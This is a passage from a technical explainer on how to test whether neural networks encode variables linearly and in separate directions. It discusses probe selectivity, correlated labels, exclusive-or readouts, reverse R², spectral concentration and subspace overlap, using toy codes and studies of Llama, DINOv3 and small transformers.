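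That advice does not suit claims about directions, which concern what a linear probe can read. Their alternative baseline is more useful here: it measures how much better the tag can be predicted from the activation than from the word alone. For parts of speech, the language model BERT beat fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag.

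Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the same probes were trained on a random model. In the invented codes, z₁ is perfectly decodable from JOINT, SEPARATE and SLANTED, but its selectivity differs. If each of the four combinations of z₁ and z₂ gets a random label, a probe on JOINT can always fit the labels, so the selectivity for z₁ is 0. For SEPARATE and SLANTED, the best control accuracy averages 97%, so the selectivity is 3 points.

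Researchers still use control tasks, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) did for part-of-speech tags. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Wang, Mallinar and colleagues tracked selectivity for 12 concepts during the training of two Pythia language models. For numerical variables, they computed selectivity as a difference in R². For statistics about sequences of two or three tokens, they gave a random label to each sequence instead of each word, so that the control matched what a probe could memorize.

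A highly selective probe can still read a different variable that happens to correlate with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Correlated labels

Suppose a layer encodes sentence length, z₂, and nothing else. In the dataset, 95% of the sentences are either short and in the past tense or long and in the future tense, with equal numbers of each. The correlation between tense, z₁, and z₂ is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The best linear prediction of z₁ is 0.9z₂, which has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The probe for tense reaches an R² of 0.81 and an accuracy of 95% on a layer that does not encode tense. It gets the same scores on held-out sentences from the same source.

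Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may only be detecting the word. To separate the two, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fitted regressions in the other direction, predicting the activations of text and speech models from features of words and grammar. Each kind of feature improved the prediction even when the other was already included.

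The cleanest remedy is a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of short past, long past, short future and long future sentences. On balanced data, the probe for tense in the length-only layer has an R² of 0. Balancing a dataset by discarding sentences can leave too few, though. In 1,000 sentences with a correlation of 0.9 between length and tense, only 25 are long and past and only 25 are short and future, so discarding the surplus leaves 100 sentences, few enough for a probe to fit any labelling. Writing new sentences for the rare combinations is usually better.

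Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so researchers may only be able to balance them in pairs. This can leave dependencies among three or more variables. If z₁ always equals the product of two other variables, for example, it can be uncorrelated with each of them, but a probe could still read it from a layer that encodes their product.

Researchers who can't balance the training data can at least test the probe on sentences with a different correlation. In the length-only layer, the probe trained at a correlation of 0.9 is 50% accurate on sentences with a correlation of 0 and 5% accurate on those with a correlation of −0.9.

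A lower score on such a test does not prove that the layer lacks the variable. For example, when SEPARATE has noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate and z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the best probe for z₁ also uses the coordinate for z₂, because length helps predict tense when the reading of tense is noisy. The probe's R² is 0.85 on data with the same correlation but 0.63 on balanced data. Retraining the probe on balanced data raises the latter to 0.80.

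Another useful check is to compare each probe's output with the labels of the other variables. This requires balanced data, because on the correlated data even a perfect tense probe would have a correlation of 0.9 with length. On balanced data, the output of the tense probe from the length-only layer has a correlation of 0 with tense and 1 with length. For the noisy SEPARATE probe trained on correlated data, the correlations are 0.80 with tense and 0.41 with length. After retraining, they are 0.89 and 0. The exact decoders for SLANTED also pass this check.

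### Reading the exclusive-or of two variables

The exclusive-or of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them is true. For variables that take the values −1 and +1, the exclusive-or depends only on the product z₁z₂, a term that only JOINT contains. A linear probe can read "both are true" and "at least one is true" from all three codes, so they do not distinguish the codes.

In early 2024, AI safety researcher Sam Marks tested whether the exclusive-or of two features can be read from a language model's activations even when the features seem unrelated. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that it often can, and Marks set out to prove him wrong. Marks used about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not". He put "Alice:" in front of some statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on activations from layer 14 of Llama-2-13B.

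The layer has 5,120 dimensions and the training set had about 2,400 statements, so by Cover's counting theorem the probes could have fitted any labels on the training set. But they were also perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements, including for the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", a combination with no obvious use to the model.

Other researchers got weaker results. One put the same two names in front of Amazon product reviews and used a different model. Probes for the separate features were over 90% accurate, but probes for the exclusive-or reached 75% at most. In the small model Pythia-70M, exclusive-or accuracy rose above 75% only at the last layer, late in the period examined. An accuracy of 75% does not require a product term, because a probe can get three of the four combinations right by detecting whether at least one feature is true.

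Marks also considered whether a wide network might contain such combinations by chance, but rejected this after probing a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Someone replied that the copy was a poor comparison because shuffling destroys the general-purpose representations that make many different readouts possible. Another researcher found that layers of random ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, do make the exclusive-or readable if the input stores each feature redundantly.

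Some probes scored well below 50% on the shuffled copy, which also revealed a flaw in the data split. The full dataset was balanced, so if the training set happened to contain too many true statements about India, the held-out set contained too many false ones. A probe that learned to associate India with truth did worse than chance on the held-out set. Keeping all the statements about each country on the same side of the split avoids this.

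A toy model offers an explanation that works even if the network has no use for the exclusive-or. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 yes/no inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were on. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. The neurons therefore fall into four groups for any pair, and a weighted sum of the groups can be used to determine whether both inputs are on.

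Other weighted sums of the same groups give any other yes/no function of the pair, including the exclusive-or, which the training never rewarded. With the typical weights that Newgas reports, reading the exclusive-or takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading one of the inputs. If the groups are equally noisy, the exclusive-or readout has about six times the noise variance.

The general reason is simple algebra. For any two variables with values −1 and +1, the average activation for each combination has the form

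h(z₁, z₂) = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂

where each c is a vector. If the effect of z₁ on the activation depends at all on z₂, then c₁₂ is not zero. In JOINT, it is as long as c₁ and c₂. On balanced data, an exclusive-or accuracy clearly above 75% shows that the activations carry the product term of the JOINT code, but not how large that term is.

In Llama the product term seems to have been small. "Contains not" and "starts with Alice" lined up with the first and third principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them), but their exclusive-or was visible only from the sixth component onwards. A small product term barely changes the encoding. If c₁₂ is a tenth as long as c₁ and at right angles to it, the encoding direction for z₁ turns by 11 degrees when z₂ changes, compared with 90 degrees in JOINT.

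The length of c₁₂ also matters for a worry that Marks raised about training data. If z₂ is +1 in every training sentence, then z₁ and z₁z₂ have identical labels, and the probe will use both directions. If c₁ and c₁₂ are perpendicular and equally long, their contributions cancel when z₂ switches to −1, and the probe's accuracy falls to chance. If c₁₂ is only a tenth as long as c₁, the probe's output shrinks by just 2%. Marks's truth probes worked on "Bob" statements after training on "Alice" statements, which fits the second case. They transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

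A network also can't make every combination readable. Products of three or more variables count as exclusive-ors too, and their number roughly doubles with each added variable. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that reading all of them for m variables takes at least about 2^(m/2) dimensions, so a layer with 5,120 dimensions could do this for at most 24 variables.

### What the checks establish

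Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. If a probe scores well on held-out, balanced data, beats a suitable control and does not track the other labelled variables, it supports such a claim, namely that the variable itself is linearly decodable in that layer for similar inputs. The probe could still be detecting an unlabelled variable that correlates with the intended one, because researchers can balance only the variables they have labelled.

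The table gives the best possible R² in each case, without noise:

| What the layer encodes | z₁, data with a correlation of 0.9 | z₁, balanced data | z₁z₂, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ only | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| SEPARATE | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SLANTED | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| JOINT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Balancing identifies the layer that lacks z₁, and the product check identifies JOINT. SEPARATE and SLANTED score the same on every check, so none of these checks can show that two variables have orthogonal directions. They also don't show whether the network uses either variable.

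## Measuring how much of the activation variance the variables explain

Checking products finds only the combinations that a researcher thinks to test. Ten yes/no variables have 1,013 products of two or more, and a layer may also encode properties that nobody has labelled. A broader test measures how much of the variation in the activations the labelled variables explain. Kutluozen and colleagues proposed it because a linear probe can recover a variable almost perfectly even when the variable explains very little of that variation.

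### Why random features make variables decodable

Suppose each number in the activation is a random function of the input, such as a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. If a variable depends smoothly enough on the input, one can write it as an average over all such functions, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A layer with d numbers contains a random sample of d functions. A probe that weights each function by its coefficient divided by d computes a sample average, which becomes more accurate as the sample grows. For k variables, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most

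kK²R²/d

where K is the largest absolute value the functions take and R bounds the root-mean-square size of the coefficients. Variables that change abruptly or in intricate ways have larger coefficients and so need wider layers.

Cover's theorem concerns labels that a probe can fit on its training data. Here the probe also works on held-out inputs, so the variable is decodable, but training the network did not make it so.

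The formula does not show whether a real layer is wide enough for this to matter. To find out, researchers need to probe an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture and fresh random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) did this for SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step. Linear probes recovered properties such as polarity and drug-likeness from its activations, but they did almost as well on the untrained copy, coming within 0.005 for drug-likeness. The architecture and the input's description of each atom were therefore enough for the probes to recover these properties. Random labels could not have revealed this, because they test what a probe can memorize, not where the information in the activations comes from.

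### Predicting the activation from the variables

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for misleading probe weights was to predict the activation, h, from the variables. Reverse R² scores that prediction:

reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the predicted activation and h̄ the mean activation. The result is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the variables explains. The ordinary R² of a probe is then the "forward" R².

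This score also comes from neuroscience. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) compared vision networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units whose activations could not be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

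For the invented codes, the calculation is short. On balanced data without noise, the vectors c₁, c₂ and c₁₂, which multiply z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ in the average activation, give

reverse R² = (|c₁|² + |c₂|²) / (|c₁|² + |c₂|² + |c₁₂|²)

SEPARATE and SLANTED have no product term, so they score 1. In JOINT all three vectors are equally long, so z₁ and z₂ together explain two thirds of the variance. The table also includes the earlier code, which stores both variables in a single number.

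| Code | z₁ alone | z₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPARATE | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| SLANTED | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| JOINT | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One number, z₁ + 2z₂ | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

The missing third of JOINT's activation variance comes from the interaction between the two variables, so it belongs to neither. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which tests methods for finding the concepts that image networks rely on, also credits interactions to no single concept. It defines a concept's true importance as the share of variance that comes from varying that concept.

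The share of variance that the variables don't explain grows quickly with the number of combinations. In the joint code for the twelve English verb forms, with equally distant points, tense and aspect explain 5/11 of the variance, or 45%. In a joint code for ten yes/no variables, the variables explain 10/1,023, or 1%.

Unlike the accuracy of an exclusive-or probe, reverse R² depends on the size of the product term. If c₁₂ is a tenth as long as c₁ and c₂, reverse R² falls only to 0.995. The two checks are therefore useful together. When reverse R² is low, a researcher can add z₁z₂ to the predictors and see whether reverse R² rises, as it does from 2/3 to 1 for JOINT.

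### The ceiling and where the variance lies

A linear prediction from r variables can vary in at most r directions. No r directions capture more variance than the first r principal components, so reverse R² cannot exceed

C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

where λ₁ to λₙ are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. (If some variables are constant or redundant, r counts only the independent ones.) Dividing reverse R² by C makes networks with different spectra easier to compare, but it can also hide the extra structure. JOINT has three components with equal variance, so its ceiling for two variables is 2/3 and it reaches 100% of it. Researchers should therefore report the raw score as well.

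Spectral concentration measures how well the variables linearly predict the largest principal components. It is the reverse R² computed after projecting the activations onto the first r principal components and rescaling each component to the same variance. A score of 1 means that all r components are linear functions of the variables, however much of the total variance they explain. SEPARATE and SLANTED both score 1. JOINT has no definite score because its three components have equal variance, so the score can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 depending on which two directions the software returns.

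### A simulation with known variables

To see how these measures behave, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables at random from a square and turned them into 256 cosine waves with fixed random settings. A small ReLU network received only these waves as input. They left some copies of the network untrained and trained others, together with a linear readout, to output the two variables, either with or without strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

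At a width of 1,024, all the networks pass the probe test:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |

The untrained network already had a forward R² of about 1 at a width of 100. Its activations formed a saddle-shaped surface over the square of variables, whereas those of the network with weight decay lay almost exactly on a plane. The weight-decay network was still nonlinear, since 2,000 test inputs produced about 1,988 different patterns of active neurons.

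Weight decay probably has this effect because reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so penalizing those weights favours networks in which the variables account for most of the variance. Without the penalty, training leaves other variation in place because it need not affect the readout. As with JOINT, dividing by the ceiling would hide the difference, because the ceiling without weight decay is itself only 0.80.

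In theory, the reverse R² of a random network approaches zero if variation unrelated to the variables keeps growing. It levelled off near 0.2 instead, which Kutluozen and colleagues attribute to the limits of finite ReLU networks. The input may be a simpler explanation, because a linear function of the two variables already explains 25% of the variance in the cosine waves, and widening a random layer adds more features of the same mixed kind.

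Spectral concentration can't replace reverse R², as the untrained network's score of 0.71 shows. The network's first two components are mostly linear in the variables, but they account for only a quarter of the total variance.

### Object positions in DINOv3

DINOv3 is a family of image networks that Meta trained without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues tested it on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes they made for the purpose. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the twelve variables are their horizontal positions and depths. There are 10,000 scenes, each drawn in two styles, one set under water and one in the Wild West. DINOv3 computes a vector for each small patch of the picture and a summary vector for the whole. For the summary vector of the medium-sized model, averaged over the two styles, the results were:

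| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The forward score for untrained networks doubles when the penalty on the probe's weights changes. Untrained networks in the study had activations with 14 to 29 times less variance than trained ones, so their probes needed larger weights and the same penalty constrained them more. A researcher who used one fixed penalty for both would greatly overstate how much training improved decodability. Reverse R² changes by at most 0.004 when the penalty changes.

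The positions explain about nine times as large a share of the variance in the trained network as in the untrained one. The share is still small, at about a third of the most that any twelve variables could explain. Some of the remaining variance must come from other properties, since the people also vary in skin colour and in the direction they face. A low reverse R² shows that the twelve positions do not dominate the layer, but not whether the remaining variance comes from curvature, interactions between the positions or other variables.

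Raw pixels are a stronger baseline than the untrained network. A linear probe on the same pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any trained network. The pixels' reverse R² was 0.17, or 42% of their ceiling, compared with 31% for DINOv3's summary vector and 47% for the average of its patch vectors. The untrained network therefore scores low partly because its random layers scramble the position code in the picture. Training preserves or rebuilds that code, but does little to make positions more prominent than they were in the pixels.

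Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, a form of cross-condition transfer. With the averaged patch vectors, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Because the gap between the networks stayed at about 0.4, they conclude that what training contributed does not depend on style.

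That seems too strong. The scale of the activations differs between styles, so a probe's raw R² on the other style is meaningless (it was −58.8 for the trained network). Rescaling the predictions from the summary vector gave an R² of 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other, far below the 0.91 within a style. The untrained network scored 0.01 and 0.02, so training produced directions in the activations that partly survive the change of style, but much of the readout is specific to one style. Training also doesn't always help. For CLIP, an image network trained on pictures with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 with training and 0.31 without, while for ResNet-50 it was 0.27 with training and 0.46 without.

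Forward and reverse scores can also rank networks in opposite orders. Forward R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest DINOv3 model to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger network can represent positions more accurately even though positions explain a smaller share of its variance, because it also represents more information about other things.

### Benchmarks where the untrained network scores higher

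On three standard sets of images, each showing a single object against a simple background, the untrained DINOv3 had the higher reverse R²:

| Images | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 |

In such simple images, position, size and colour account for much of the variation between images. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. The activations of the untrained networks also vary in very few directions, so one or two variables with a large effect on the image can explain most of their variance. A high reverse R² therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling puts the trained network ahead of the untrained one on MPI3D (0.53 to 0.42), but not on the other two datasets.

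The comparison also depends on how the researcher encodes the variables. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network leads by 0.56 when cyclic variables such as hue are encoded as points on a circle, but the trained network leads by 0.08 when each is encoded as a single number.

For example, suppose a layer encodes the time of day as a position on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. The time completely determines the activation, but a linear function of the time in hours explains only 3/π² of the variance, or about 30%. If the researcher instead uses the sine and cosine of the hand's angle as predictors, reverse R² is 1.

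Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curved code of this general kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A linear regression that uses the character count as a single numeric predictor would understate how much of the activation variance the count explains. For a variable with few values, a researcher can avoid this by giving each value its own yes/no predictor, though this requires estimating more coefficients.

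### Small shares of variance can matter

Reverse R² gives more weight to directions with more variance, but the network's output may depend mostly on directions with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified held-out inputs perfectly by both features, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. Training on the complex feature before the simple one narrowed the gap, so the shares depended partly on the order in which the network learned the features.

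The mismatch can be much larger in language models. In GPT-2's final layer, two directions carry 90% of the variance. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) removed the variation along both, which had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which carry 99% of it, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 29 to 269. Quemy also found that pushing activations a fixed distance along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output about a fifth as much as pushing them the same distance along random directions.

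Such dominant directions often come from "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The 99.9% figure was for Qwen-2.5-7B, where variables encoded at right angles to that component could have a reverse R² of at most 0.001, even if they explained all the remaining variance.

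Delisle and Tan remove the first component before training sparse autoencoders, and reverse R² could likewise be recomputed on what remains. This can change the result considerably. For example, their autoencoders for Qwen reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Leaving out the first token of each text is sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B this cut the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%. A dominant component affects spectral concentration less, because after the rescaling it counts as only one of r.

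Even within the vector for a single concept, a part that explains little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinks of something, such as a sport, and then names it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part built from directions that dispose the model to say particular words, and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping one concept for another along that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap along the remainder.

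### Full scores without separate directions

A linear probe can fail to recover the variables even when reverse R² is 1. For example, if the only activation is z₁ + 2z₂, the variables explain all of its variance, but a linear probe predicts z₁ from it poorly. Correlated variables can also inflate reverse R², just as they inflate a probe's score. Reverse R² should therefore be reported with the probe's score, and both should be measured on balanced data.

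Even together, the two scores cannot distinguish SLANTED from SEPARATE. When z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, the variance they explain is |a₁|² + |a₂|², which depends on the lengths of the encoding directions and not on the angle between them. The spectrum changes with the angle but does not determine it. SLANTED, whose directions are 30 degrees apart, has 93% of its variance along one component, whereas SEPARATE has 50% along each of two. Two perpendicular directions of unequal length could also produce the 93%. To find the angle, a researcher has to directly compare the coefficients of the reverse regression, which on balanced data are the encoding directions themselves.

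## Finding each variable's subspace and measuring the overlap

In SLANTED, each variable moves the activation along a single line, so one angle is enough to compare two variables. Most variables span more than one dimension. For example, the three tenses span a plane and the four aspects span three dimensions, so a researcher testing whether tense is orthogonal to aspect has to estimate both subspaces and then compare them.

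### Estimating the subspaces

One way to find a variable's subspace is to change the variable and watch how the activation moves. Shai and colleagues call this a "vary-one" analysis. For tense, it would go like this:

1. Choose a group of inputs that differ only in tense, such as "She drove her car", "She drives her car" and "She will drive her car".
2. Subtract the group's mean activation from each activation in the group. This removes what the frozen properties contribute.
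3. Do the same for many other groups, with other aspects, subjects and verbs, and pool the results.
4. Compute the principal components of the pool and keep the first k as the tense subspace. A common rule is to keep enough of them to explain 95% of the variance.

The researcher then freezes tense and varies aspect.

The first step is hard with real sentences. "She will drive her car" has one more word than "She drove her car", so the estimated tense subspace also includes some effect of length. Shai and colleagues avoid this by generating artificial data.

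The other way is to use probe weights. A probe for a variable with several values has one weight vector per value, and these vectors span a subspace. This method doesn't require controlled inputs, which helps when one variable can't be changed without affecting others. But it finds decoder subspaces, and the angles between these can differ from the angles between the encoding directions.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ have perpendicular encoding directions, and a third variable has a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to each of them. The probes for z₁ and z₂ must both cancel the third variable, which tilts their weight vectors away from its direction and gives them a cosine of 0.56 with each other. Probes can also have perpendicular weight vectors when the encoding directions overlap.

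### From decoder weights to encoding directions

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that turns decoder weights into encoding directions, which they call activation patterns. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. With least squares, it is easy to see why this works. The fitted weights are Σₓ⁻¹ times the covariance between the activation and the label, so multiplying by Σₓ leaves only that covariance. For two equally common classes labelled −1 and +1, it equals half the difference between the class means.

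In SLANTED, the covariance matrix is [1.75, 0.43; 0.43, 0.25] and the decoder for z₁ is (1, −1.73). Multiplying them gives (1, 0), which is the encoding direction a₁. The correction also works on Haufe and colleagues' example of a classifier that puts twice as much weight on an uninformative channel as on the informative one. The class means and covariances they give imply an overall covariance matrix of [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives the pattern (2.67, 0), which is zero for the uninformative channel, as it should be.

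For several probes, the formula is

A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹

where the columns of W are the probes' weight vectors and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of their outputs. The last factor matters when the variables are correlated in the dataset. If z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.5, correcting each probe for SEPARATE on its own gives the patterns (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Correcting them together gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). This only removes the influence of variables that have a probe, so an unlabelled variable that correlates with z₁ still contaminates its pattern.

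Brain researchers routinely use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity and takes absolute values of the resulting patterns, because a pattern's sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled. Squared cosines don't depend on the sign either.

The correction also removes an ambiguity in the probe weights for JOINT. The coordinates of a JOINT activation always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every weight only shifts the probe's output by a constant. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and (2, 2, 0, 0) therefore decode z₁ equally well, as do (1, −1, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 2, 0) for z₂. The first weight vectors in each pair are perpendicular to each other, while the second have a cosine of 0.5. Multiplying by Σₓ gives the same patterns for both versions, because the activations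 do not vary in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1).

### Principal angles

Two planes can share one direction and be perpendicular in the other, so a single angle can't describe their overlap. There is one principal angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

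To compute them, put an orthonormal basis of each subspace (perpendicular vectors of length 1) in the columns of two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. The subspace overlap is the average of their squares:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ) / m

where m is the dimension of the smaller subspace. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal in the ordinary dot product and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. Skipping the orthonormal basis and multiplying the raw probe weights would mix the angles up with the lengths of the weight vectors.

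Random subspaces overlap a little. In n dimensions, a random subspace of dimension k captures on average k/n of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the expected overlap between two random subspaces is the larger of their dimensions divided by n. For two planes in 120 dimensions, this is 0.017. But if the activations vary in only 12 of those dimensions, two random planes within those 12 have an expected overlap of 0.17. A researcher who compares real activations with the 0.017 baseline may mistake overlap that arises because the activations vary in few dimensions for a special relationship between the two variables.

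The overlap also depends on k, the number of components kept for each variable. If SEPARATE had a little noise, setting k = 2 would make both subspaces the whole plane and raise the overlap from 0 to 1. Reporting the overlap for several values of k is therefore safer.

### The three codes

The vary-one analysis finds one direction for each variable in SEPARATE and SLANTED. In JOINT it finds two for each variable, because the effect of each variable depends on the other. For z₁, they are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Pooling the groups keeps both directions. Averaging the groups, as a comparison of class means does, would leave only (1, 1, −1, −1).

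| Code | Overlap of probe weights | Overlap of vary-one subspaces | Sum of dimensions | Dimension of the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPARATE | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| SLANTED | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| JOINT | 0 | 0.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |

The "union" pools all the vary-one activations for both variables. The JOINT probe uses the smallest-norm weights that decode the variables exactly.

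SLANTED has an overlap of cos²30°, or 0.75, with every method. This is the first test in the sequence that distinguishes it from SEPARATE. For JOINT, the probe weights for z₁ and z₂ are orthogonal, and so are the corrected patterns, but both methods miss the interaction. The vary-one subspaces for z₁ and z₂, however, share the direction of the product z₁z₂ and are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap is 0.5.

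### Dimensions that add up without being orthogonal

The last two columns of the table are a second test, which Shai and colleagues use alongside the overlap. It rests on a standard result for two subspaces A and B:

dim(A + B) = dim(A) + dim(B) − dim(A ∩ B)

where A + B is the subspace that A and B span together and A ∩ B is what they have in common. In JOINT, the sum exceeds the union by 1 because the two subspaces share one direction.

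The appendix of their paper states that dimensions add up only when the intersection is zero, and treats a zero intersection as the same thing as orthogonality. But a zero intersection only means that the subspaces are linearly independent. The two lines in SLANTED, for example, meet only at the origin but are 30 degrees apart. The dimensions of orthogonal subspaces always add up, so checking whether they do can rule out orthogonality but not establish it.

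In practice, researchers count the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which makes the test slightly stricter. When two equally strong variables each have one direction and the angle between them is θ, the largest component of the pool explains (1 + cos θ)/2 of the variance. This share exceeds 95% when the angle is below about 26 degrees, so the count would be one instead of two, revealing the overlap. At 30 degrees, the share is 93%, so SLANTED still passes the test.

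The threshold can also hide an interaction. If an otherwise factored code has a product term a tenth as long as the main effect of z₁, that term accounts for 1% of the variance in the vary-one data, and we count only one dimension for z₁.

Counting dimensions is still useful because it can detect sharing that pairwise overlaps miss. A thousand random directions in 100 dimensions have an average pairwise overlap of only 0.01, so any two look almost orthogonal. But their dimensions sum to 1,000 and together they span only 100, so such a layer would be in superposition.

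### A transformer trained on five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues applied both tests to transformers. They generated the training data from five independent processes running in parallel, so they knew exactly which variables it contained.

Three of the processes are Mess3 processes, each with three hidden states. At every step, a Mess3 process stays in the same state with probability 0.7, then emits one of three symbols, which matches the state 60% of the time. The other two are Bloch Walks, which emit one of four symbols and whose state is a point in a disc. A single quantum bit can simulate a Bloch Walk, but no model with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can.

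The five symbols at each step form one token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations, each assigned an arbitrary number. The transformer receives only sequences of eight such numbers and learns to predict the next one. Nothing in the input indicates that each token is made up of five parts.

To predict as well as possible, the network needs to track what the past tokens reveal about each process. For a Mess3 process, this is a probability for each of the three states, and because the probabilities add up to 1, two numbers are enough. A Bloch Walk also needs two. A factored code for all five processes therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas a joint code takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

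Linear regression from the activations accurately recovered the state of knowledge about all five processes. This doesn't show whether the processes are disentangled, because regression would also succeed if the activations encoded them jointly.

The number of dimensions is more informative. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the last block's output activations. After training it took 11, which is close to the 10 predicted for a factored code, whereas a joint code would have needed 135.

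The network in the main experiment had only 120 numbers in each activation, too few for the full 242-dimensional joint code, so it may have used fewer dimensions only because it had to. Larger networks provide more convincing evidence, because they had 480 numbers per activation, enough for the full code, but still used about as few dimensions as the smaller one.

Activations can occupy few dimensions without giving each process a separate subspace, so Shai and colleagues also ran the vary-one analysis. They varied one process's symbols while holding the other four processes' symbols fixed, centred the activations within each fixed configuration, and pooled the results. Counted separately, the five processes' subspaces needed a total of 14 dimensions, while their union needed 12.

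In a joint code, the directions in which one process moves the activation would depend on the network's estimates of the other four, so a single process could span (3 − 1) × 3⁴ = 162 dimensions. The five together would sum to 810, against a union of 242. The gap between 14 and 12 is much smaller, but it suggests that the subspaces still share some directions. Each Bloch Walk needed four dimensions for 95% of its variance, twice the prediction.

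The dimensions of subspaces can add up even when the subspaces aren't orthogonal, so their overlap is better evidence of whether the directions are separate. Before training, the subspaces for different processes overlapped substantially for every value of k. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only within the first two components of each, and further components continued to overlap. The first two components account for most of the variance that each process causes, and projecting the activations onto them preserved most of the predicted geometry. The network therefore represents the main part of each process in a plane nearly orthogonal to the others, and some of the rest in directions that overlap.

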